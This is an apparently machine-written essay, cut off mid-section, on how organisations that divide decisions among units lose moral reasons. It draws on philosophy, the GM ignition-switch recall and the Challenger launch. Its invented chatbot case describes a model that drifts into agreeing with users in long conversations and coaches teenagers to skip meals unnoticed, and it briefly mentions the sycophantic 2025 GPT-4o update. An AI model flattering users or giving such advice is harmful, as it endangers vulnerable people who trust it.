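# How Organisations Lose Moral Reasons When Decisions Are Divided

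## What it means for an organisation to lose a moral reason

Companies, hospitals and government agencies seldom leave an important decision to one person. They divide the work among units (teams, departments or committees), each with its own task and measure of success. Technology companies usually make release decisions this way. A release decision is a decision to make a product or an AI model available, or to widen its use. Engineers build the product, testers try it out, lawyers check whether it is legal, and a committee of senior managers, who may have done none of this work, votes on whether to release it.

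Large companies have to divide decisions. When they do, someone in the organisation may see that a product will hurt people, but the managers who decide may never consider this harm, even though nobody set out to ignore it.

Philosophers would say that the managers have missed a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses T. M. Scanlon's phrase for a reason, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act, such as a risk to people outside the company. According to the entry, reasons help determine what a person ought to do, and they are also things to attend to while deliberating. In an organisation, a reason can bear on what ought to be done without anyone attending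 to it. A danger to customers, for example, counts against a release even if nobody on the committee has heard of it.

A moral reason is lost when someone in the organisation had it, or several people each held part of it, but nobody weighed it in the final decision and nobody intended to leave it out. To weigh a reason is to compare it with the reasons on the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of Sarah, who promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs her reason to rest. If she had forgotten the promise, she would have had nothing to compare. A reason can be lost even if no harm follows and even if weighing it would not have changed the decision. The definition leaves open whether an organisation itself can judge and act on moral reasons, a capacity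 that philosophers call corporate moral agency.

### A fictional release

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an update to its chatbot. The testing unit scores the chatbot's answers on a fixed set of short conversations. The product unit tracks how many people use the chatbot and for how long. The security unit checks whether outsiders could break in or extract private data, and the legal unit checks the update against laws and contracts. Each of these four units sends a one-page summary to a committee of three senior managers, who decide by majority vote.

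In an invented case, a tester reading transcripts from a small chatbot trial finds a problem that the scores do not capture. The chatbot answers questions about food sensibly in short conversations, but in very long ones it sometimes comes to agree with the user, and it has advised several teenagers on how to skip meals without their parents noticing. The tester writes a note about it. An analyst in the product unit knows that teenagers hold a large share of the very long conversations, but has not read the transcripts. Knowledge of the harm and of how many people it might reach is therefore split between the two. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, raised similar questions about what happens to testers' doubts.

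American courts have dealt with knowledge scattered in this way. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided in 1987, a customer had cashed several cheques at once for a total of more than $10,000 on thirty-one occasions, and the bank had failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The appeal court approved this instruction. Lawyers call the principle the collective knowledge doctrine, though Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) describes it as appearing only sporadically in the case law. The case did not really need the doctrine, since two head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report. Still, the judge's example illustrates how the parts of a reason can lie with different people.

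### Five fates of a reason

Five things can happen to the reason against releasing the update, and the company's records would differ in each case.

| Fate | What happens in the example | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | Nobody reads the long conversations, or nobody sees the harm in them | Raw transcripts at most |
| Lost | The tester writes the note, but it drops out before the vote and nobody meant it to | The dated note, and no mention of it in the committee's papers or minutes |
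| Deliberately suppressed | A manager removes the concern so that the committee will not see it | The note, and an edit or message that reveals the purpose |
| Weighed and outweighed | The committee discusses the advice and releases the update anyway, perhaps because the current version gives worse advice | Minutes that state the concern and what prevailed over it |
| Weighed and followed | The committee delays or changes the update because of the advice | Minutes that give the concern as the ground for the change |

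The outcome alone will not distinguish these cases, because in all but the last, the update goes out and the same teenagers may get the same advice.

Some harms go unnoticed because nobody could have foreseen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Judith Thomson's example of a person who flips a light switch at home and, by a freak coincidence, causes a lightning flash that burns a neighbour. Philosophers disagree about whether such an unforeseeable harm bears on what the person ought to do. The chatbot company would have a weaker excuse, since it could have read its own transcripts. If nobody did, the company failed to look for the harm, and better communication between testers and managers would not have helped because the testers would have had nothing to report.

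A lost reason differs from a suppressed one in intention, which is hard for an investigator to establish because the documents can look identical. A manager who cuts the tester's finding to fit the summary on one page means to save space. Another who cuts the same line to spare the committee an uncomfortable discussion means to keep the reason from being weighed. Managers can also suppress reasons more subtly, without touching any particular concern. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, describes how a company's management could split employees into compartments so that no individual ever has full knowledge of the company's illegal acts. If managers draw up the units for that purpose, the reasons that fall between them are suppressed rather than lost.

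Carelessness is harder to classify. The judge in the bank case told the jury not to convict for mistakes or accidents, but allowed it to find that the bank had acted wilfully if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. On the definition used here, managers who are merely indifferent still lose reasons, since they do not intend any reason to go unweighed, but they may be much more to blame than managers who were unlucky.

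The sociologist Ron Westrum made a similar distinction between cultures. In his typology, which DORA's *Generative organizational culture* reproduces for software teams, people in power-oriented organisations punish messengers, people in rule-oriented ones neglect them, and people in performance-oriented ones train them. Moral reasons are probably most easily lost through neglect. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, classifies information failures by cause, as epistemic blind spots, risk denial or structural impediment. The two classifications do not match one to one, because the same cause can produce different failures. Because of a blind spot, nobody may notice the dieting advice, or a manager may read the tester's note and fail to recognise it as a warning.

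In practice, how much anyone can find out often depends on the minutes. A line such as "safety discussed, no objections" could describe either a committee that weighed the dieting advice or one that had never heard of it. Official inquiries face the same problem. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, recounts the national commission's findings on the 2010 explosion at the Macondo oil well, which killed 11 workers. The commission found that the decision process had not adequately ensured that staff fully considered the risks of saving time and money. It added that, "whether purposeful or not", many of the decisions that raised the risk had saved the companies both. That wording covers both people who knowingly accepted the risk and people who never thought about it.

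Thompson criticises the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for describing failures without identifying who failed, in sentences such as "Information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". Readers cannot learn from these who had the information or who should have received it, so they cannot tell which job to redesign. A useful record of the chatbot release would name the tester and the people who received the note, and would state what each recipient passed on and which papers the three managers had in front of them when they voted.

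Even good records can be incomplete. *Making soft intelligence hard*, an interview study at three healthcare sites, found that some safety concerns may never reach managers and leave no trace in the formal reporting systems; they stay in "a hidden world of confidences and half-secrets." If the tester had mentioned the transcripts only to a colleague over lunch, an investigator would conclude that nobody had noticed the problem. Document-based counts of lost reasons are therefore likely to be too low.

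### The single-decider test

An organisation can also fail to weigh a reason for causes unrelated to dividing the work. The company may not care about its users' health, for example, in which case a single owner would also have released the update without considering their health. To distinguish this from a loss through division, one can ask whether one informed person with the same values, making the whole decision, would have weighed the reason.

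In this question, "informed" means that the person knows what the organisation's members knew between them at the time, and no more. The encyclopedia's entry on reasons for action mentions a similar standard, on which objective reasons are considerations that an informed adviser would take into account, though that adviser, unlike the single decider, might know about the freak lightning flash. "The same values" means that the person wants what the company wants, including revenue, and is not unusually virtuous. "The whole decision" means that no part of the matter is left to somebody else.

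If the chatbot company has a policy of protecting minors and acts on it when it gets the chance, the single decider would surely have considered the dieting advice. She might still have released the update, but the test concerns only what she would have considered. If the actual committee did not consider the advice, the division of work explains the difference. If the single decider would not have considered it either, the problem is the company's values, and reorganising its units will do little good. Those values are hard to identify when the company's published principles conflict with its habits. How its managers respond to concerns that clearly reach them is probably a better guide than the published principles.

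An obvious objection is that no such person could exist. A large company divides its work because no individual can master the test results, the law, the security of the system and the habits of its users. Every organisation would fail if compared with someone who knew all of this, so the test would show only that the people in organisations have limited minds.

The single decider does not need everything the units know, only what bears on this decision, in the detail a specialist would use to explain it to a colleague. The tester's finding and the analyst's figure fit into one paragraph. The bank made a related complaint in 1987, when it argued that the judge's instruction invited the jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. The appeal court rejected this because the bank's compartments were "common to all large corporations" and, in the court's view, the corporation's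 knowledge was the sum of what was held in them. Failing the test does not show that a company knew anything or broke any law, only where the reason was lost.

The objection still has some force when a reason has many parts that mean nothing until specialists have spent months putting them together. It is then hard to know what one informed person would have seen, and the reason is closer to one that nobody noticed.

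### Reasons a reviewer may rightly ignore

Not everyone in the company needs to weigh everything. The security reviewer is right to leave out the expected revenue, the chatbot's tone and the dieting advice when she decides whether the update passes. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why this can be reasonable.

In a 1975 book, Raz gives the example of Colin, a father who has promised his wife that in decisions about their son's education he will act only for the son's interests. Colin would like to resign from his job and write a book, which private school fees would make impossible. This is a real reason against the private school, but because of his promise he should not act on it. Raz called the promise an exclusionary reason, a "second-order reason to refrain from acting for some reason" (quoted in Kiesewetter, *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*,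 2024). Ordinary reasons for or against an act are first-order, and a second-order reason concerns which of them to act on.

Excluding a reason differs from outweighing it. A teacher who likes a pupil should keep that liking out of the grade, and a stronger liking does not justify even a slightly higher mark. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, borrows this example from Scanlon and argues that roles and organisations depend on such limits. If everyone in a role weighed every consideration afresh each time, their decisions would be wildly inconsistent and the organisation could not coordinate its work. The committee can learn something from the words "passed security review" because the reviewer considered only security. Thompson describes what can happen without such limits. The agency that regulated offshore drilling before the Macondo explosion was also responsible for promoting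 it, and Thompson judges that promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without the corruption that investigators found there.

Adams also explains why an excluded reason need not be lost. A vegetarian sets aside the fact that a hamburger is tasty, but a companion who eats meat may still choose it because it is tasty. A reason excluded from one kind of choice still counts in others. So the dieting advice can be irrelevant to the security verdict and still count fully against the release, provided that someone else weighs it. The reviewer's role does not prevent her from forwarding a transcript that she happens to see. Exclusion also has limits. A starving vegetarian may eat the hamburger, and a reviewer who found the chatbot coaching a particular child through a dangerous fast could hardly use her job description as an excuse to ignore it.

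Philosophers have criticised the idea of exclusionary reasons in several ways. Michael Moore, whom Adams quotes, doubted that a rule could strip a moral consideration of its force: "We do not have anything like this kind of sovereignty over morality." If an animal lies suffering beside a motorway where stopping is illegal, its suffering still matters. Daniel Whiting argues that exclusionary reasons are incoherent, because a person can do something for a reason but cannot choose, for a further reason, which reason to act on. Someone who keeps a promise because she promised deserves credit. Someone who tries to act on that reason to gain a reward for creditable conduct does not, so she cannot really be acting on the promise. Sekine (2026), in *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*, replies that this claim about credit is plausible only if the "right reason" for an act already includes second-order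 reasons, which Whiting set out to rule out. Kiesewetter objects to a consequence that Raz drew from the idea, that a person ought sometimes to act against the overall balance of reasons.

The security reviewer's case depends little on which side is right. Her narrow task only has to leave the weighing of reasons to somebody else. It doesn't have to cancel the moral force of the dieting advice, which was Moore's worry, or make it right for the company to act against the balance of reasons. But if, as Kiesewetter holds, what one ought to do depends on the balance of all the reasons, the company will get its release decision right only by luck unless somebody weighs those reasons together.

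The sociologist Barry Turner wrote in 1978 that an organisation builds in the potential for catastrophe when it coordinates its decision-makers by persuading them to "agree that they will all neglect the same kind of consideration" (quoted in Howd, *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, 2018). The security reviewer may neglect the dieting advice, and so may the lawyer if no law covers it. If the three committee members then rely on four favourable summaries alone, nobody will have weighed the harm to the teenagers, even though every reviewer did the job properly.

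## How dividing the work leaves reasons outside everyone's task

The fictional chatbot company cared about minors, so one informed person deciding for it would have considered the advice on skipping meals. But the American philosopher John Ladd argued in *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970) that people who decide in an organisation's name cannot count moral reasons as reasons. If Ladd was right, even the informed person would have had to disregard the teenagers, and better communication between the units would not have helped.

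### Ladd's argument

Ladd was writing about bodies with official roles and set purposes, such as companies and government departments, and drew on Herbert Simon's studies of how administrators decide. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An official who decides in an organisation's name makes the organisation's decision, not a personal one.
2. What defines an organisation is a set of specific goals, such as making a profit.
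3. Its decisions are rational to the extent that they serve those goals, given the facts.
4. So only considerations that bear on the goals can count for or against a decision.
5. Honesty, kindness and sparing people harm are not among the goals.
6. So officials cannot count these as reasons in their own right while they decide for the organisation.

Moral matters can still enter a decision as facts about what will help or hinder the organisation's goals. The chatbot company's managers could treat the dieting advice as a likely cause of a lawsuit or a scandal that would drive users away. If neither was likely, the advice would not affect their decision. Ladd compared organisational decisions to a game whose rules fix which reasons the players may give. A chess player who gives up a bishop to cheer up a losing opponent may be kind, but kindness doesn't count as a reason for a move in chess.

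Ladd did not recommend any of this. He concluded that the organisational ideal of rationality conflicts with ordinary morality, and that the resulting dilemma is one source of alienation in industrial society.

The weak point in Ladd's argument is the claim that sparing people harm is never among an organisation's goals. A hospital exists to make patients better. A company can adopt a rule against selling any product that fails a safety test, however much revenue it loses, and its managers then have an official reason to hold such a product back. If "goals" means everything an organisation is committed to, it can include moral commitments, and Ladd's conclusion does not follow. If it means only things like profit and output, the argument does not describe hospitals or companies with serious safety rules.

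A defender of Ladd could answer that an official who applies a safety rule is giving weight to the rule rather than to the harm it is meant to prevent, and would stop caring if the company repealed the rule. That may matter a good deal to whether the organisation deserves moral credit, but it matters less to the customer, who is protected either way. The official's motive makes a practical difference when whoever wrote the rule did not foresee a harm, or when somebody has to judge whether the rule applies, because an official who cares only about the rule has no reason to look beyond its wording.

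So organisations can have moral constraints, and Ladd's argument does not hold for all of them. But a company can have such a constraint without giving any of its units the job of applying it.

### Local goals and separate thresholds

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. Sales staff want to please customers, production managers want steady output, and others look after inventory or profit. Nobody works out an overall goal that reconciles these wants. Each department handles a limited set of problems and judges its decisions by its own goal, which Cyert and March called local rationality. Each department only has to reach an acceptable result, not the best one, and when two goals conflict, managers often attend to one first and the other later.

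Cyert and March were explaining prices and output, and they thought firms could tolerate inconsistencies between departments' goals because they usually had some spare money and time to absorb them. Moral reasons are easier to neglect than sales targets. A production manager complains if production falls behind, but there may be nobody to complain about a risk to outsiders that no department's goal covers. Teams of AI agents can similarly drop a constraint when they split up a task.

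Acceptable results can also add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose that five units each work on one part of a product, and each accepts a 1% chance that its part will cause serious harm. If the five chances are independent, the chance that no part causes harm is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or about 95.1%. The chance that at least one part does is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

If the company's directors would have accepted only a 2% risk, the product is more than twice as risky as they would allow, even though every unit kept to its limit. Two such units would have a combined risk of 1.99%, but a third would raise it to almost 3%. To keep the total for five units to 2%, the company would have to limit each one to about 0.4%.

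The 4.9% total assumes that the five parts fail independently. Without that assumption, the total could be as high as 5%, if no two parts could ever fail together, or as low as 1%, if all five could fail only together, from one shared cause.

The calculation leaves out a risk that is probably more serious, because it assumes that every route to harm runs through one unit's part. If two parts are safe alone but dangerous together, no unit's 1% includes that danger, and tightening the limits won't help. The 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The 4.9% total, however, is easy to find, because one person with all five figures needs only to multiply. If nobody does, the company has lost a reason even though its units together held all the parts of it.

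### People who keep to their roles

Somebody in one of the five units could still ask about the total. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) offered an explanation of why people often don't. He thought that modern life suffers from compartmentalisation. Each sphere of activity, such as the family, the office or the sports club, has its own norms, and these determine which considerations people treat as relevant there.

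MacIntyre came across a mild case in the 1970s, while taking part in a study of the American electric power industry. Executives gave somewhat different answers to substantially the same questions depending on whether they were answering as executives, as parents or as concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could seriously consider reducing overall power use as consumers or citizens, but not as executives. MacIntyre suggests that if one of them had proposed it at a policy meeting, the others might have treated it as a joke, and that a speaker who persisted would have become "a source of background noise rather than a participant."

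Another of the lecture's examples is the death of a child in a car accident. The family sees it as a loss that nothing can make up for. The carmaker's executives see it as part of an annual death rate that they accept in exchange for the benefits of selling cars, and the family's lawyers can put a monetary value on it based on recent jury awards. According to MacIntyre, a person can take up one of these attitudes only by temporarily shutting out the other two. Someone who went from the graveside to the executives' meeting and then to the law firm might not notice the conflict.

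In these examples nobody lacks information. The power executives knew the case for using less electricity but set it aside at work, so a better report would not have helped.

MacIntyre accepts, as Raz did, that roles can rightly exclude some reasons. But a clerk in a lost property office who knowingly hands a gun back to a dangerously paranoid owner cannot use the duties of the job as an excuse. Even a clerk who did not know might be to blame for not finding out.

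The lecture's main case is J, a railway official who scheduled trains. Early on, J was mildly curious about what they carried, and his superiors told him firmly to attend to his own job. He got into the habit of not asking. Later the trains carried munitions and took Jews to extermination camps. When people questioned J afterwards, he said sincerely that he had not known and that it was not for someone in his position to know.

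MacIntyre rejects this defence even though J was telling the truth. He argues that doing a job well naturally leads a person to ask whether to keep doing it this way, and that people who never ask have trained themselves not to. Each of them is "co-author", along with the people around them, of their own divided self, and so shares responsibility for what they fail to know.

This is persuasive about J, who had once been curious and gave it up, but less clearly so about someone who never had the chance to question a role. MacIntyre also holds that people learn to question their roles only in the kinds of family, workplace or school where others challenge their judgement, and that compartmentalised societies offer few such places. A person who has never known one seems to have had little to refuse. Matthew Sinnicks argues in a doctoral thesis that MacIntyre overstates how far people accept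 the prevailing definitions of success. If so, many people in meetings may privately hold the reasons their roles exclude, and could raise them if asked.

### How General Motors classified a faulty switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because the ignition key turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could turn it from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the ignition switch may have disabled the airbags. Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to the switch.

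The fullest account is *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), from the internal investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas. Another account is the statement of facts that GM admitted in its 2015 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Neither is neutral, because GM hired Valukas, who also represented it in the settlement, and admitted the statement of facts in return for a deferred prosecution. Still, Valukas's investigators interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, according to his Senate testimony (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

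GM's engineers knew from the start that the cars stalled. They classed stalling as a matter of "customer convenience". The investigation, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, described this as "something annoying but not particularly problematic". The engineers who studied the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key to "Accessory" also disabled the airbags.

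The switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", in the words of the report that NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes, and investigators struggled to identify anyone who had actually decided. The main groups had these tasks:

| Group | Task | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| CPIT and VAPIR committees | Consider changes to cars in production | Engineers presented possible fixes in early 2005, and GM closed the inquiry that March without action |
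| Product Investigations | Investigate suspected safety problems in cars on the road | Its engineers took the switch to a review meeting in summer 2005 |
| Investigation Status Review | Pick out possible safety defects to consider for recall | Those present in 2005 decided that the switch was not a safety concern |
| Executive Field Action Decision Committee | Decide on recalls (three vice-presidents) | The switch did not reach it until after a fresh review in November 2013 |

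GM's Vehicle and Process Integration Review (VAPIR) committee should have caught the problem. According to Valukas, GM drew its members from across the car's systems so that they could recognise when a fault in one system affected another. A presentation to the committee on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

Once the engineers had called stalling an inconvenience, GM would fix it only if the repair was worth its cost. The engineers rejected a better switch and a better key because neither was "an acceptable business case", and GM turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. If the engineers had called stalling a safety defect, federal law would have required GM to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, within five working days. GM therefore had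 a duty to protect the public against unreasonable risk, which is the kind of moral constraint Ladd's critics point to. The duty made no difference because staff applied it only to faults already classed as safety defects.

The label also led GM to overlook the drivers. Its February 2005 notice went to dealers, not consumers, and only about 430 customers ever received the key insert that GM later offered as a remedy. The label discouraged further investigation as well. The engineers thought stalling wasn't a safety problem partly because they didn't know that the airbags lost power too, and once stalling was classed that way, nobody had much reason to check what else lost power.

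The label was doubtful even given what the engineers did know. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that GM should fix the switch whatever the cost. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, objected that in May 2004 GM's own senior committees had approved a recall of other models for stalling. In GM's defence, NHTSA had agreed that stalls were not always safety defects. After the investigation GM gave up the distinction, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that it would now treat any unexpected shutdown as a safety concern (The Truth About Cars, *Barra Returns To Face Congress Post-Valukas Report*, 2014).

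### Loss and fault at General Motors

The risk that the airbags would fail is the best example of an unintended loss. By 2001 some GM employees understood that the airbags would not work if the key was in the wrong position. The engineers who studied the stalls knew the key slipped. A single person who knew both facts and followed GM's recall policy would have recognised a safety defect in 2005.

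GM missed another chance in 2007. A police officer who examined a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin reported that the key had apparently been in the accessory position, which had prevented the airbags from inflating. GM had an electronic copy of the report that year, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Also in 2007, an engineer who worked with GM's lawyers began tracking Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed, without knowing why.

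GM's lawyers had also divided their work. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, one group handled safety issues and another handled product liability claims. At a meeting in July 2012, a newly hired lawyer asked why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues replied that the engineers were still looking for a solution, and the lawyer took this to mean that the legal department had done all it could. Their answer fits MacIntyre's account. When members of Congress sent GM questions in 2014, Lee Godown (2014), a GM vice-president, replied that several people had to supply the answers because "no single person at GM was involved in all of the events".

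The performance manager raised his objection about steering and brakes during the 2004 inquiry, so it was not lost in this way, but his view did not prevail. If his colleagues considered the objection, they weighed a moral reason and reached the wrong answer, which is a failure of judgement rather than communication.

Other parts of the story suggest individual responsibility. The engineer in charge of the switch knew in 2002 that it fell short of GM's specification. He was tired of what he called "the switch from hell" and unwilling to delay production, so he told the supplier to carry on. In 2006 he approved a stronger switch for new cars but, against GM's normal practice, kept the old part number. Investigators who later compared older and newer Cobalts could not understand why only the older ones failed. When they asked the engineer in 2012, he denied any relevant change. Valukas told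 the Senate that keeping the number had concealed the change. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing published in *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), committee member Diana DeGette complained that the investigation had not fully explained either the original approval or the redesign. Without knowing the engineer's motives, it is hard to say whether he hid the danger or did not see it.

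The service bulletin that GM sent to dealers in 2005 is a clearer case of suppression. The U.S. Department of Justice found, and GM admitted, that a senior manager in Product Investigations kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. The manager was hiding the problem from the regulator, not from GM's own committees.

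Ignorance cannot explain the last two years either, because from about the spring of 2012 certain GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags and that people had died in such crashes. They kept the matter out of the formal recall process while they looked for an affordable remedy and a complete explanation. That October, GM staff assured NHTSA that the company handled safety problems promptly. Tim Murphy, who chaired the House hearing, interpreted the internal investigation as finding incompetence and neglect but no cover-up. That fits the years before 2012 fairly well, but the later years fit the charge that prosecutors brought in 2015, a scheme to conceal facts from a regulator. They charged no individuals.

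Cost may have mattered throughout. The investigation said the engineers focused on cost because they failed to see a safety defect, but *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014) quotes a passage in which it could not rule out that "the atmosphere of cost-cutting" had delayed a solution. If cost-cutting did cause delay, one informed person with GM's priorities might also have been slow to act, and merging the committees would have solved only part of the problem.

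Even after the formal process began, nobody gave the three vice-presidents information about the deaths, so they felt no urgency to decide, according to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*. The first recall came about six weeks later and left out some of the affected cars.

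## How concerns are lost on the way up

The three vice-presidents at General Motors could act only on what other people told them, and so can the chatbot company's committee. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon called part of this problem "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes it on without the evidence or the doubts. The people who receive the conclusion can seldom check it, so they can only decide how far to trust the sender. Large organisations need this practice, because without it the committee would have to read every transcript.

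### Four summaries of one note

Suppose the tester's note about dieting advice goes through four summaries before the vote. The tester's team leader mentions it in a weekly report, the head of testing writes the unit's one-page summary, a release manager condenses the pages from all four units into a briefing, and an assistant turns the briefing into a slide.

| Document | Text about the problem |
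|---|---|
| Tester's note | In very long conversations the chatbot advised several teenagers on how to skip meals without their parents noticing. I have read only a few transcripts and don't know how often this happens. |
| Weekly report | Some poor dieting advice in very long conversations, frequency unknown |
| One-page summary | All scored tests passed; some answers get worse in very long conversations |
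| Briefing | Testing passed, minor known issues |
| Slide | Testing: passed |

Nobody here lies or means to hide anything. The team leader leaves out the mention of teenagers, and the head of testing leaves out the mention of food. The release manager, who has read nothing about harm, adds the word "minor", a judgement the tester never made. Lack of space only partly explains these changes, since "Passed, but may coach teenagers to skip meals" would have fitted on the slide.

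Suppose each of the four writers has a probability of 0.8 of keeping the essential doubt, which is that the chatbot may be harming teenagers and nobody knows how often. The probability that it survives all four summaries is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

So the committee will probably never see the doubt, even though each writer is fairly careful. For it to reach the committee four times out of five, each writer would have to keep it about 95% of the time.

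The 0.8 is invented, and multiplying it assumes that whether one writer keeps the doubt has no bearing on whether the next one would. Colleagues with the same training may well keep and drop the same things. The doubt would survive with probability 0.8 if they agreed perfectly, but only 0.2 if no two of them would ever drop the same doubt. The probability is also unlikely to stay constant, because each writer works from a weaker version of the doubt than the previous writer did. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6 and then 0.5, the doubt would survive about 17% of the time.

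### The seals on Challenger

The best-documented case of concerns that never reached the top is the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

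NASA divided launch approval among four levels. Contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified their own work at Level IV. Project managers at Level III checked that work, and those responsible for the boosters were at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was above them at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, was at the top at Level I.

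Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. After one bad case in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. The paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews was several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem.

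The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this with two ideas. One is the normalisation of deviance, which she summarised in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997). The people who assessed the boosters found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and decided it was acceptable. Each decision became a precedent for the next, and they gradually accepted more damage.

The people who recommended the earlier shuttle launches, including the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch, had reasons each time. Sometimes several flights without seal damage followed a flight with it, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. The worst damage so far came in January 1985, after the shuttle had spent three freezing nights on the launch pad, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return. By the middle of 1985 the seals were eroding on every flight, and they took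 this regularity as a sign that they understood the joint.

Vaughan's other idea is structural secrecy, the way an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from people who might have stepped in (Vaughan 2006, *NASA Cultures*). Unlike uncertainty absorption, which happens in a particular message, structural secrecy comes from the arrangement of levels, forms and reporting lines, and it can operate even if every message is accurate. For example, NASA required its projects to log anomalies and submit them to Level II. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no reports tracking it from flight to flight. General Motors did much the same when it classed stalling as a matter of customer convenience.

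### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They calculated that the O-rings would be at about 29°F at launch. The coldest on any previous flight, the flight of January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber is stiff, and the engineers feared that it would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

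That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a telephone conference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the data and objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. The rule might have delayed the launch until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty.

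Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing during the break. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the earlier damage. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation without the engineers.

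Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he answered that he had none beyond the data already shown and had been trying to get more since October.

When the data are inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. The same evidence would keep Challenger on the ground under a rule of "launch only if we can show it is safe", but let it fly under "launch unless someone can show it is unsafe". Boisjoly points out that Mulloy's own judgement that the data were inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch.

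The engineers' concern was not passed up the approval chain beyond Level III. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had advised telling Aldrich about it, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships and ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he regarded the seals as a Level III issue that had been resolved at that level. At five in the morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, who was outside the approval chain, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but everyone now agreed there was no problem.

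Four senior officials, including Moore and Aldrich, said they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The launch director, Gene Thomas, added that his team would not have launched below 53°F if they had known. He said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what he would have decided. It is better evidence that he would have considered the objections, which is all the single-decider test requires.

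### Pressure or structure

Mulloy and Reinartz, both managers at Marshall, had heard the engineers' case, so someone at NASA did weigh it, but it did not reach Moore and Aldrich. Whether it was lost or suppressed on the way depends on what the Marshall managers intended, and accounts of that differ.

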